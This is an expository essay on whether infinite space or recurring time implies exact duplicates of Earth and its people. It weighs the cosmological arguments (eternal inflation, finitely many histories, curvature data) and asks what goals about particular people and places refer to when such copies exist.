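# Exact duplicates in infinite and recurrent universes, and what goals about particular people and places refer to

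## Exact duplicates and local goals

An exact duplicate of a person or planet is another that matches it in every internal detail, past and present. Nobody has ever observed one, but several models of the universe imply that they exist. If space is infinite, and matter fills the rest of it much as it fills the part we can see, then very far away there may be a region that matches ours down to the particles, including an Earth and a person on it with your face, your memories and your name. In other models, history repeats, so duplicates exist at different times. Whether duplicates exist is a question for cosmology, but metaphysics and ethics are needed to work out what they would mean for somebody who cares about one particular person or place.

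Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin take up both questions in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. They hold that everything that could happen to you will happen to somebody exactly like you, but not that it will all happen to you. If you once nearly emigrated but stayed, then somewhere a person whose life had matched yours up to that decision emigrated.

### The observable universe and what may lie past it

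Light travels at a finite speed and the universe has a finite age, so we can see only things whose light has had time to reach us. Cardiff University's *Telescope observations reveal universe's hours-old baby pictures, scientists say* (2025) gives the age as 13.8 billion years, with an uncertainty of 0.1%. Davis and Lineweaver's *Expanding Confusion* puts the present distance to the limit of what we can see, which cosmologists call the particle horizon, at about 46 billion light-years. This distance is greater than 13.8 billion light-years because space kept expanding while the light travelled. The sphere inside the particle horizon is the observable universe.

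In practice our view stops slightly short of that. For roughly the first 380,000 years, space was filled with a hot fog of charged particles that light could not cross. The oldest light telescopes can detect, the cosmic microwave background, dates from when the fog cleared. In *Many worlds in one*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2001) compare O-regions, which are regions the size of our observable universe, followed from that time to the present.

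The horizon is a limit on what we can see. An astronomer in a galaxy at the edge of our observable sphere would have her own sphere, with our galaxy near its edge, and could see a great deal that we cannot. In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark (2003) compares objects beyond our horizon to ships beyond the horizon at sea, which we accept as real because we would see them if we moved or waited. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Could the Universe Be Finite?*, a Nautilus excerpt from his 2024 book, that if the universe stopped exactly where our view stops, we would be exactly at its centre. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and nothing else in astronomy suggests that we occupy a special place.

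None of this makes the universe infinite. A finite universe would have either an edge, which has no direct support, or a closed shape, in which a traveller who kept going straight would return to the starting point. Measurements fit a space with little or no overall curvature. Such a "flat" space could be finite or infinite, though people often assume it is infinite. Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe*, count 18 classes of flat space. Space connects back to itself in some way in 17 of them, and it is not known which of the 18 describes our universe.

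If space looped back on itself within the range of our sight, we would see the same ring of hot and cold patches in the microwave background in two different directions. Searches of maps from the WMAP and Planck space missions found no significant matches. Mihaylov and colleagues explain that any loop through our position must therefore be longer than about 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which that light comes. That is roughly 90 billion light-years. The limit is weaker than it looks because loops that do not pass through our position can be two to six times shorter than cosmologists had supposed, according to Scientific American's *We thought we knew the shape of the universe. We were wrong*.

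A finite universe a thousand or even a billion times wider than the part we see would give no reason to expect a second Earth. The radius of the observable universe in metres is a number with 27 digits. By Tegmark's crude estimate, the distance in metres to the nearest copy of a given person is a number with about 10²⁹ digits.

### Exactly alike, or one and the same

The word "same" has two meanings in ordinary speech, and most of the confusion about duplicates starts there. If you and a friend each have a new coin of the same value from the same mint, saying that you have "the same coin" means that the two coins are alike. If your friend says that the coin in her hand is the same coin she dropped yesterday, she means that there is only one coin. Two friends reading their own copies of *Middlemarch* are reading the same book, but if one spills tea on her copy, the other copy stays dry.

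Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is likeness, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* explains that qualitative identity comes in degrees. A poodle and a Great Dane share the properties that go with being a dog, and two poodles share more. Numerical identity has no degrees, and each thing is numerically identical only to itself. The name comes from counting, since we count x and y as one thing only if they are numerically identical. Two perfectly matching coins count as two because they are qualitatively but not numerically identical.

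Either of the two relations can hold without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* uses the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. It is one pan throughout, though not exactly alike at the two times. A planet that warms by three degrees is likewise one planet throughout.

In a closed universe, the same group of quasars (very bright, distant galactic cores) could appear in two parts of the sky because its light reached us by two routes. Astronomers call the two images "topological clones". Mihaylov and colleagues note that these would be hard to recognise, because we would see the group at two different ages and from two different angles. The images might look quite different even though they show the same group. Two duplicate Earths in an infinite space, by contrast, would be exactly alike but would still be two planets with separate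 populations, so a flood on one would not affect anyone on the other.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Here, two distinct objects or regions are duplicates if their internal states and histories match exactly, at the finest level of detail physics allows.

"Distinct" means that no planet is its own duplicate. "Internal" excludes a thing's surroundings. The philosopher David Lewis made much the same distinction between a thing and its surroundings in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties*. On his account, perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has because of how it itself is, but differ in extrinsic properties when their surroundings differ. For example, the weight of a coin's metal is intrinsic, or nearly so, while being in a museum is extrinsic. "History" makes the definition stricter. A coin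 minted this morning that matched a coin from 1900 atom for atom would not count as its duplicate, because the older coin has circulated for a century and the new one has not.

Knobe and colleagues define a region's history by what each small part of the region contains at successive moments. In Newtonian physics, one could make the parts and the intervals as small as one liked, so an exact match would require agreement to infinitely many decimal places. In quantum mechanics, there is a finest level of detail. Vilenkin, in an excerpt from a 2006 book for general readers, gives the example of moving a chair by one centimetre, or by 0.9, 0.99, or 0.999. Past some point, the displacements are so close that nothing could tell them apart, even in principle. Two regions that agree at that level of detail agree in everything that can be compared, so "exactly alike" has a definite meaning.

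A near-duplicate matches only within some tolerance, which has to be stated because almost any two things resemble each other by a loose enough standard. The two copies of *Middlemarch* match letter for letter but not fibre for fibre, so they are near-duplicates with respect to the text. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, uses a demanding standard when he writes of infinitely many near-duplicates of you and of everything you love. His term "sibling galaxy", in the Nautilus excerpt, is loose enough to include Andromeda.

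Arguing for exact duplicates takes an extra assumption that arguing for near-duplicates does not. In 1979 Ellis and Brundrit argued that an infinite and roughly uniform universe should contain regions with histories very similar to ours. Garriga and Vilenkin concluded that some regions have histories identical to ours, but to get there they also assumed that a region can have only finitely many distinct histories. Someone who doubts that assumption can still accept near-duplicates.

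Regions that have matched up to now may not go on matching. Garriga and Vilenkin claim that infinitely many O-regions share our history up to the present. Their futures may differ, because quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to what comes next and in general does not determine it. Knobe and colleagues apply the same point to an earlier time. On their account, infinitely many planets were exactly like Earth three hundred million years ago. Some of them later had mammals and some did not, and a very small share of them have people.

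Tegmark's opening example is similar. Your twin has lived a life identical to yours until now, when one of you puts the page down and the other reads on. Tegmark adds that a larger match should last longer. If everything within 100 light-years of you matches everything within the same distance of your twin, he argues, you will both have the same experiences for the next century, because no outside influence can reach either of you sooner. This reasoning covers only outside influences. On Vilenkin's account, where one initial state can lead to many outcomes, chance events inside the matching spheres could make the two lives diverge well before the century was up.

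### A goal and its reach

A local goal is a goal about a particular person, thing or place, such as my sister recovering or this library staying open. Wanting as many goldfinches as possible is not a local goal, because it isn't about any particular goldfinch. The reach of a goal is the set of objects whose condition counts towards whether the goal is met. Reach doesn't depend on power, so a planet beyond the horizon, which our signals may never get to, could still lie within a goal's reach if its fate affects whether the goal is met.

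The goal "keep this planet habitable" can be read in two ways. It may apply only to the planet the speaker is standing on, whatever that planet is like. Or "this planet" may be short for a kind of planet, a rocky one with oceans, a breathable atmosphere, forests and people. The goal then applies to any planet of that kind.

As long as there is only one such planet, it makes no difference which of these the speaker had in mind, because on both readings she gets what she wanted if and only if Earth stays habitable. She may never have asked herself which she meant, since nothing in her life would have required her to.

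Suppose there are two such planets, and that they matched exactly until this morning. An asteroid from outside the matching region then sterilises the speaker's planet, and nothing strikes the other. If her goal was about the planet she lived on, it has failed. If it was about planets of that kind, the result depends on whether she wanted at least one of them to stay habitable or all of them, which she never had to specify. The goal is met if she wanted at least one, but not if she wanted all. If both planets had survived, the goal would have been met on any of these readings.

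A speaker who dislikes this result might add detail to the description, such as one large moon, a continent with a particular outline, and a city called Lisbon on a river called the Tagus. Enough detail will eventually rule out every near-duplicate and leave only Earth, but no amount of internal detail can rule out an exact duplicate, because the duplicate has every internal feature that Earth has. The exact case therefore deserves separate treatment, and philosophers cannot dismiss it as an exaggerated form of the ordinary fact that many things are alike.

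If Knobe and colleagues are right about the physics, infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours up to now will continue even if ours perishes within the century. They argue that whether this should make someone less afraid of nuclear war depends on why that person is afraid. Someone who values the particular people and institutions now on Earth has no reason to feel differently, but someone who fears that the universe would be left without anything like humanity would be mistaken.

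How much of this anyone should accept depends first on physics: whether infinite space would contain copies of Earth, and whether a repeating history could also produce copies over time. Next are two questions in metaphysics, whether duplicates differ in anything at all and what makes a speaker's "this planet" refer to one of them when so many match. The remaining questions are about goals and value. How does a goal stated as a description come to cover every copy? Is it reasonable to care about one person rather than about anyone exactly like her? Does another copy of something good add any value? Can an act on one planet change anything in a universe full of copies? How far a local goal reaches depends on the answers.

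## The argument that infinite space contains copies of Earth

The argument assumes that space contains infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe, that a region of that size can have only finitely many histories, and that each region's history is independent of the others, with the same nonzero chance of matching ours. If these assumptions are true, then with probability 1 infinitely many regions share our history, and each of them contains an Earth. In *Many worlds in one*, Garriga and Vilenkin admit that the argument is far from a rigorous proof, though they think it makes the conclusion "rather plausible".

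Most of the doubt about the argument concerns whether there are infinitely many regions. Observations could one day show that space is finite, but never that it is infinite, because we can observe only a finite part of it.

### Infinitely many regions

Ellis and Brundrit (1979) assumed that space is infinite and that matter fills it at about the same average density everywhere. It follows that there are infinitely many galaxies and planets. Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, set out the 1979 argument step by step to criticise it. They accept this inference but not the assumption behind it. We have observed uniformity only in the part of the universe we can see. Extending it past the horizon requires a further postulate, the cosmological principle. Soler Gil and Alfonseca think agnosticism is the reasonable attitude to what lies beyond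 the horizon, especially when the extension is to infinity.

The argument requires matter to be spread uniformly through space, as well as space to be infinite. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, Tegmark (2007) describes two infinite universes that would contain hardly any planets. In one, matter fills a finite island and the rest of space is empty. In the other, matter follows a fractal pattern that thins out at larger scales. He thinks galaxy surveys weigh against both, because they show no coherent structures larger than about 10²⁴ metres, roughly 1/400 of the distance to our horizon. The surveys are good evidence about our own neighbourhood, but increasingly weak evidence about regions farther away.

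Garriga and Vilenkin wanted to derive the infinity from a physical theory. They start from inflation, the theory that space briefly expanded extremely rapidly before the hot, dense state usually called the big bang. Kallosh and Linde (2025), in *On the Present Status of Inflationary Cosmology*, explain that a field fills space and its energy hardly thins out as space expands, so the expansion stays fast. The expansion also acts on the field like friction, so the field moves only slowly towards its lowest energy. Inflation ends when the field gets there. In their simplest model, lengths grow by a factor of e^(φ²/4), where φ is the starting value of the field in natural units. A starting value of 15.5 is enough to multiply lengths by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶.

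Quantum fluctuations also push the field at random, sometimes back uphill. Where that happens, inflation lasts longer and produces more space, and in some of the new space fluctuations push the field uphill again. According to Garriga and Vilenkin, in most models some part of the universe is inflating at any given time, and the total volume of the inflating parts keeps growing. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. Knobe and colleagues describe a version in which space starts in an unstable "false vacuum" that decays at random, much as radioactive atoms do, but expands faster than it decays. Inflation then stops only in patches, called bubbles or island universes, and we live in one.

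### How an infinite space fits inside a bubble

A bubble measured from outside starts tiny and has a finite size at every later moment. Garriga and Vilenkin still hold that the space inside it is infinite. Both descriptions can be right because people inside and outside would disagree about which events happen at the same time.

The simplest case is a bubble in ordinary flat spacetime that starts at a single point and whose wall moves outward at almost the speed of light. If clocks fly out from that point in every direction and at every speed below that of light, the faster ones run slower. A clock that stays put reads one hour after one hour of outside time. A clock moving at 87% of the speed of light reads one hour after two hours outside, when it is 1.7 light-hours away, and a clock moving at 99.5% reads one hour after ten hours, when it is almost ten light-hours away. Clocks can move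 arbitrarily close to the speed of light, so there is no limit to how far away a clock can be when it reads one hour. The events at which the clocks read one hour therefore form an infinite surface, given by T² − X² = 1, where T is the outside time in hours and X is the distance in light-hours.

Inhabitants of the bubble would naturally date events from its beginning, since the temperature and density of the matter around them depend on the time elapsed since then. They would therefore treat everything on the surface as simultaneous, and for them space one hour after the beginning is infinite. For an outsider, nearly all of that surface is still in the future, because the infinite space inside the bubble extends over infinite time as measured outside.

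Ellis and Stoeger (2008), in *A note on infinities in eternal inflation*, accept this geometry for a bubble that starts at a point, but they deny that any real bubble does, because quantum tunnelling produces a patch of some small width ε. The time from a point at the edge of the patch to the surface grows without limit for more distant parts of the surface, rather than being one hour everywhere, and its square increases roughly as 2εT. A physical process that depends on the whole patch would therefore reach the nearer parts of the surface first and would never finish. Ellis and Stoeger conclude that the bubble approaches infinity but never reaches it, so infinitely many identical civilisations do not exist at present.

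How much this matters depends on one's view of time. Ellis and Stoeger hold that spacetime grows as events happen and that its future parts do not exist yet. Someone who thinks past and future are equally real can reply that the bubble's whole spacetime contains infinitely many regions, whichever events we call simultaneous. Even if Ellis and Stoeger are right about time, the number of regions grows without limit, and a finite number is enough for a copy of Earth. Their objection would then mean only that most copies are still to come. It does not apply to a space that was infinite from the start, as in Ellis and Brundrit's paper.

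### Evidence on the size and shape of space

Cosmologists describe the curvature of space by a number, Ωk, which is zero if space is flat. It is negative if space is closed, like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a ball, and positive if space is open, where the angles of a very large triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. If space has the same closed curvature everywhere, it is finite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, point out that open space, like flat space, can connect back to itself and so be finite. Firm evidence that Ωk is negative would therefore strongly support a finite universe, but with a value of zero or above, the universe could be either finite or infinite.

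The latest measurements slightly favour an open universe. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined distances from the DESI survey of galaxies, quasars and hydrogen gas with data on the cosmic microwave background. They found Ωk = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard deviations from flat. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy that large about one time in twenty. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) reports 0.0027 ± 0.0012, or 2.5 standard deviations, but it uses DESI distances and much of the same microwave data, so it is hardly an independent confirmation. The size of the discrepancy also depends on how the microwave data are analysed. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports 2.4 standard deviations and cites a result that drops below two under a different analysis.

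In *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) measured curvature directly, without the microwave background, by comparing the distances of exploding stars (supernovae) with independent measurements of how fast space was expanding at different times. Three collections of supernovae gave values of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26, each roughly two standard deviations from flat. These values are more than a hundred times larger than the DESI value, which weakens the support they seem to give for an open universe. The preference for an open universe also weakened when Turner and colleagues dropped the nearer supernovae, and in one collection the central value became negative. Earlier microwave data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, had favoured a closed universe. Adame and colleagues judge their own result consistent with flatness, and the other measurements give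 little reason to disagree.

If the hint became a detection, it would matter for eternal inflation. *It's All Ok* (2025) converts it to a radius of curvature of about 21 Hubble lengths, or some 300 billion light-years. According to Kallosh and Linde, most models of inflation predict a space flat to about one part in ten thousand. *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012) concludes that an Ωk below −0.0001 would rule out eternal inflation of any kind in our immediate past. An Ωk above +0.0001 would rule out the kind driven by fluctuations in a slowly sliding field, but not the kind in which a false vacuum decays into bubbles. The central DESI value is about twenty times this upper threshold. The *CMB-S4 Science Book, First Edition* (2016) also treats a large positive value as compatible with false-vacuum inflation. This fits the example above, in which the surface traced out by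 the clocks is itself an open space.

A measured curvature of exactly zero would not prove that space is infinite either. Inflation drives space close to flatness but cannot make it exactly flat, as Ellis points out in *Dynamics of Inflationary Universes with Positive Spatial Curvature*. A slightly closed, and therefore finite, universe with a curvature too small to detect will always fit the data.

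Searches for loops in space have similar limits. Copi and colleagues report that statistical analysis of the Planck maps raised the lower limit on the distance to our nearest repeated image from 98.5% to about 103% of the diameter of the sphere from which the microwave background reaches us, though only for the few shapes examined. They expect a comprehensive search of the same data to reach about 105%, and a future satellite, LiteBIRD, to reach perhaps 120%. In their calculations for flat spaces, the microwave temperature pattern becomes indistinguishable from that of an endless space at about 130%, so a universe that looped back on itself at twice the width of what we can see would look infinite to us.

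### The standing of eternal inflation

Inflation has a good record in tests. Kallosh and Linde list its successful predictions, including that space is nearly flat and that early variations in density were small and had almost, but not exactly, the same strength at every scale. Physicists are still divided over it. The *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) had 1,675 respondents, who volunteered online, and 51% accepted inflation, according to the University of Waterloo's *Largest-ever survey of physicists puts Standard Model of cosmology under scrutiny*. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) collected 85 answers at a specialist conference, where inflation was the most popular option but fell short of a majority.

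The successful tests of inflation concern its last stretch, which left marks on our sky. Eternal inflation is the further claim that inflation continues for ever somewhere else. Whether it does depends on how the field behaved at earlier times and in places we can't see.

By the criterion in *Renormalization in Liouville gravity and stochastic inflation* (2026), inflation driven by a changing field becomes eternal when the field changes so slowly, relative to the expansion, that a finite starting region can be expected to produce an infinite volume of ordinary space. Seo (2026), in *Reheating surface volume renormalization and eternal inflation under broken scale invariance*, also accounts for the observation that the early variations were not equally strong at every scale. In Seo's analysis, this small difference breaks up the fractal structure of eternal inflation at large scales and moderates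 the condition for avoiding eternal inflation.

Some critics reject eternal inflation outright. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), a review of the limits that string theory may place on cosmology, reports an argument by the physicist Tom Banks that eternal inflation would need infinitely many independent quantum states, whereas the entropy of the universe appears to be finite. This is awkward for Garriga and Vilenkin because they also rely on finite entropy, though only within each region, to show that the number of histories is finite. The review also describes working models of eternal inflation, so the matter is open. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) finds "no solid argument" for eternal inflation in the usual reasoning about fluctuations. It also shows that the problem can disappear if quantum states collapse spontaneously,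 as some modified versions of quantum mechanics propose.

Eternal inflation also faces the measure problem, which *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) still describes as unsolved. If every outcome happens infinitely often, physicists need a rule for saying which outcomes are more common, and different rules give different answers. This makes eternal inflation hard to test, though it doesn't show that the copies are absent. Anyone who believes in the copies because of inflation's successful predictions should be uneasy that eternal inflation, an extension of the theory, makes no clear ones.

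### Finitely many histories

Garriga and Vilenkin argue that regions of space can differ in only a limited number of ways. Without such a limit, even an infinite and uniform space could lack exact copies. They divide a region's spacetime into cells, each a small volume followed for a short time, and describe each cell by the average values of a few quantities, such as the electromagnetic field, the gravitational field and the density of charge. They sort each average into one of a limited number of bins, much as one might round a temperature to the nearest degree. A history is then a list of the bins for every quantity in every cell, so if the numbers of cells and bins are finite, the number of possible histories is too.

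Quantum mechanics limits how finely the cells and bins can be divided. Two descriptions count as separate alternatives only if they decohere, meaning that they do not interfere with each other as waves do, so each has its own probability. If the cells are too small or the bins too narrow, the descriptions interfere, and it no longer makes sense to say that one thing happened rather than the other. Knobe and colleagues give the example of a box containing a single radioactive atom. A history of the box specifies which cell holds the emitted alpha particle at each moment. The cells have to be larger than the particle's quantum wavelength, or the histories interfere.

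Garriga and Vilenkin also estimate the number. They use the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and the distance light travels in that time. The universe is about 10⁶¹ Planck times old, so the spacetime volume of an O-region is about (10⁶¹)⁴, or 10²⁴⁴, in these units. If Nc is the number of cells and Nb the number of bins, the number of histories N is roughly Nb multiplied by itself Nc times, and so

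ln N ≈ Nc × ln Nb.

The uncertainty principle limits how narrow the bins can be. In a cell of width L, fixing the average of a field more precisely than 1/L makes its rate of change so uncertain that the average would not stay in its bin for as long as the cell lasts. The exact number of bins hardly matters, because ln N depends only on its logarithm. Cells of the Planck size, the smallest considered, put ln N below about 10²⁴⁴. Garriga and Vilenkin regard this as a gross overestimate, since decoherence probably requires far larger cells. Cells the size of an atom are about 10²⁵ times wider, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ times fewer of them, which lowers the bound on ln N to less than 10¹⁵⁰.

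A separate argument for finiteness comes from entropy, which here is the logarithm of the number of independent quantum states available to a region. The physicists Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind conjectured that a region's entropy cannot exceed a quarter of the area of its boundary, in Planck units. This bound fails for some collapsing regions and for very large regions of an expanding universe, and Raphael Bousso has suggested a revised version. Garriga and Vilenkin assume only that some finite limit exists. A region then has finitely many distinguishable, mutually exclusive alternatives at each moment, so it has finitely many possible histories over a finite number of moments. Its quantum state can still vary continuously, because states can combine in any proportions.

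Someone who distrusts both calculations might accept a more modest one. If minds work like digital computers, through separate firings of neurons, then a finite number of minds working for a finite time can carry out only finitely many sequences of operations. Garriga and Vilenkin mention this as the easier case. This argument would imply duplicates of everyone's thoughts, but not of physical objects such as rocks.

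The mathematician Rucker rejects the premise in *Against Recurrence #1*. He complains that physicists picture matter as if it were built from toy bricks, and argues that if matter were instead endlessly complex, an infinite universe would have room for endless variety. Nobody can rule this out, but it would require new physics underneath quantum mechanics, and the argument for near-duplicates would still hold.

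Soler Gil and Alfonseca also object that the count assumes space is made of discrete units, for which astronomers have found no evidence. This seems to be a misreading, because the cells are divisions in a description, like the squares of a map grid, and space itself can be smooth. Their objection that physicists disagree about the decoherent-histories approach to quantum mechanics is stronger, although the argument from entropy depends less on that approach.

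Their objection from gravity is that gravitational energy can be negative, so the energy density of matter can in principle rise without limit while the total energy stays finite. No finite set of bins would then cover every case. Garriga and Vilenkin respond by putting all densities above the Planck density into one bin. Soler Gil and Alfonseca protest that every history passed through such a state at the big bang, and that the Sun and Earth orbit a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. But the histories being compared start about 380,000 years after the big bang, when the region was almost featureless. The black hole also stays in the description, because the gravitational field outside it, which is what affects us, is one of the recorded quantities. The single bin does hide differences deep inside black holes, and Garriga and Vilenkin concede that treating two histories that differ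 only there as the same is "somewhat 'subjective'". Only the limit on entropy, if it holds, would cover those places too.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca also suggest that expansion could keep increasing the number of possible histories. It may well do so, but the number is still finite at any given date, and the argument concerns histories up to the present. Expansion might prevent two regions from continuing to match forever, but nobody in this debate claims that they would.

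### Why our history should repeat

If there are finitely many kinds of history and infinitely many regions, at least one kind must occur infinitely often, but it need not be ours. Rucker illustrates this with the infinite set {2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, ...}, which contains every positive even number and the number 3. The set has two kinds of number, odd and even, but 3 is the only odd one. Earth's history could likewise be the only one of its kind.

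The argument also needs probabilities. On Garriga and Vilenkin's account, quantum fluctuations during inflation set the starting conditions of each region, and every history that the conservation laws allow has a probability above zero. Call the probability of our own history p. If the regions are independent, the chance that none of n other regions shares our history is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance of finding no match is about 37% after a million regions and about one in 22,000 after ten million. This chance shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. The same is true if we start counting after the first billion regions, or after any other finite number, so if there are infinitely many regions, infinitely many of them share our history.

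The general result is called the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the events in a sequence are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

The lemma fails without independence. Suppose a single coin toss decided the outcome in every region. Each region would have a 50% chance of heads, and the probabilities would add up to infinity, yet half the time there would be no heads anywhere. The probabilities also must not decrease too quickly from region to region. If the chance of our history halved with each successive region, the sum would be finite and there would be only finitely many matches, even in infinite space. This is why the argument needs matter to be spread uniformly beyond the horizon.

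Garriga and Vilenkin expect distant regions to be independent. They propose choosing regions that are far apart, because neighbouring ones share some of the broad pattern in the microwave background. An infinite space has plenty of such widely separated regions. The argument works even without full independence, as long as the chance of our history occurring in the next region is always at least some fixed amount above zero, whatever happened in the regions already counted.

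The fact that our history happened does not prove that its probability was above zero. When a dart hits a board, the chance of its hitting exactly that point was zero. According to Soler Gil and Alfonseca, Ellis and Brundrit admitted in a note that our existence does not show that life had a probability above zero. But if there are only finitely many histories, all those with zero probability also have zero probability taken together, so we can safely assume that ours is not among them. That reasoning would fail for a continuous range of histories, as it does for the points on the dartboard.

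"With probability 1" is also slightly weaker than "certainly". Knobe and colleagues grant that an infinite universe could contain just a few regions like ours, but set the possibility aside because its probability is exactly zero. Infinitely many planets have life and infinitely many lack it, so dividing one number by the other makes no sense. But under the same assumptions, they argue, the share of planets with life inside a sphere approaches a definite value as the sphere grows without end. This value, the limiting frequency, equals the probability that quantum mechanics assigns to a planet having life, so a history can be very rare and still occur infinitely often.

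### When the number of histories is infinite

Ellis and Brundrit worked with classical physics, so they had no finite count of possible histories to rely on. They argued instead that life would still have some chance under conditions slightly different from ours, and that only finitely many DNA-based organisms are possible because DNA molecules cannot be arbitrarily long. The claim about DNA shows at most that genomes repeat, and people with nearly the same genome, such as identical twins, still live different lives.

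Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that there are so many possible classical histories that none has to repeat. Infinitely many planets could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but histories that vary continuously form a larger infinity that can't be numbered this way, so every planet could have a different history. This is a good objection to the claim that exact duplicates must exist in classical physics.

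They also argue that even near-duplicates have zero probability. They represent a planet's history as a curve through an abstract space in which each point stands for a complete arrangement of things. Histories within some tolerance of ours fill a tube around that curve. The tube has a finite volume and the space has an infinite one, so they divide the first by the second and get zero.

That division assumes that every equal volume of the abstract space is equally likely, which no probability distribution over an infinite volume allows. If the space were cut into a countable series of finite pieces, each piece would have probability zero, and the total would be zero instead of 1. The same method would show that nobody is between 1.6 and 1.7 metres tall, because ten centimetres is a zero fraction of an endless scale of possible heights. Cosmic starting conditions cluster, as heights do. According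 to Tegmark, inflation makes almost uniform conditions the most likely ones, with variations of around one part in 100,000, and gives every other condition some probability as well. A tube of positive width can then have a positive probability, in which case some of infinitely many independent regions will almost certainly fall inside it. It is also doubtful that the infinite volume is relevant, because the comparison is between finite regions, and the possible arrangements of one finite region with limited energy don't become more numerous because other regions exist.

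Their remaining argument is from chaos. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow. They argue that two histories that differ even slightly at the start will move apart, so no two can stay close for 13.7 billion years. Chaos does make matches rarer, because two regions must start out much more alike to stay similar for that long. But over a finite time it magnifies differences by a finite amount, so the probability of a match falls without reaching zero. Soler Gil and Alfonseca also assume that any two histories begin with at least the minimum difference that the uncertainty principle allows. That assumption is in dispute, because on the quantum count two regions can start in the same bins for every quantity. Chance events may later separate them, but there is some probability that the same chance events happen in both.

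### How far away the nearest copy would be

A small example shows why the distances are so large. Suppose space consists of cubic regions, each completely described by 100 random bits that are equally likely to be zero or one. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible regions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so we would have to search about that many others to expect one match for ours. They would fill a cube whose side is the cube root of that number, or about ten billion region-widths, so the nearest copy is typically about that far away. As Rucker notes for the cosmic case, searching as many regions as there are possibilities gives a 63% chance of a match, and searching ten times as many gives better than 99.99%.

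Every three additional bits of detail double the distance to the nearest copy, because they multiply the number of possibilities by eight and the cube root of eight is two. Going from 100 bits to 200 increases the distance from 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁰ region-widths.

Tegmark does the same sum with real matter. He asks how many protons could fit into our observable universe if its temperature were no higher than 10⁸ degrees, and arrives at about 10¹¹⁵ slots, of which protons actually fill only about 10⁸⁰. Each slot is full or empty, which gives 2 multiplied by itself 10¹¹⁵ times, and he takes the cube root to get a distance. These are his estimates:

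| What matches | Distance to the nearest one |
|---|---|
| A person | about 10^(10²⁹) metres |
| A sphere 100 light-years in radius | about 10^(10⁹¹) metres |
| The whole observable universe | about 10^(10¹¹⁵) metres |

Few changes to the calculation make much difference to numbers this large. Tegmark's figure for the observable universe is first calculated in units of that universe's radius, and converting it to metres adds only 26 or 27 digits to a number that already has about 10¹¹⁵ digits. Even taking the cube root only divides the number of digits by three. Done exactly, his arithmetic gives 10^(10¹¹⁴), which he rounds up to 10^(10¹¹⁵).

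Your nearest copy is probably much closer than the table suggests. Tegmark treats all arrangements as equally likely, but the processes that formed planets and drove evolution here operate everywhere, and he thinks our observable universe alone has at least 10²⁰ habitable planets. However, he counts possible states at one moment, and a duplicate must also match in its history. Garriga and Vilenkin count whole histories and allow a far larger number, with an exponent of up to 244 instead of 115. If the number is larger, the copies are farther away, but they are just as certain to exist in infinite space.

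So copies do not strictly require an infinite universe, only one much wider than these distances. But it is hard to find a model that produces a finite universe that large. A closed universe with Ωk at −0.0001 would have room for about 140,000 regions the size of ours. Physicists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which multiplies lengths by about 2.7, and it would take about 2 × 10²⁹ e-folds to stretch one metre to 10^(10²⁹) metres. The *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* mentions a model in which inflation looks eternal from within but stops after more than 400 e-folds. Four hundred e-folds would multiply lengths by a 174-digit number. In Kallosh and Linde's simplest model, the field can start no higher than about 10⁵, which allows 2.5 billion e-folds if one ignores the random quantum pushes. Lengths would then grow by a factor with about a billion digits, far fewer than the 10²⁹ digits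 needed. Unless the nearest copy is far closer than Tegmark's figure, a finite universe of this kind would probably contain only one of you at a time, though it might produce others later if it lasted long enough.

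## Recurrence in time

A universe with room for only one Earth at a time could still produce another one later. In strict recurrence, the whole universe repeats exactly the same history again and again. In statistical recurrence, every possible state of a region eventually comes back by chance, much as endless shuffling will return a pack of cards to any given order. A woman who nearly left Lisbon but stayed will stay in every cycle if recurrence is strict, but if it is statistical, some of the later women who match her up to that decision will leave.

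Philosophers before the twentieth century argued mostly about strict recurrence. Modern physics supports the statistical kind at best.

### The Stoic cycles

The Stoics, a school of philosophy founded in Athens around 300 BC, taught strict recurrence. Salles's *The Stoic Cosmos* reconstructs the physics behind the doctrine. The Stoics believed that the sun, moon and stars consist of fire and feed on the Earth's water. Eventually the water runs out, and the fire of the heavens spreads downwards and burns everything up. Once the fuel is gone, a new world forms that is identical to the last. The cycles have no beginning or end, so the present world is already a repetition.

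The drying out of the Earth explains why the world ends, but not why the next one should be the same. According to Salles, the Stoics thought that a fully rational god would have to make the events of each new world match those of the one before. They also compared the fire to a seed, which grows into the same world each time. *Eternal Recurrence and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (Schapiro, 2026) quotes the Christian bishop Eusebius, who reports their view that the fire contains the causes of everything past, present and future.

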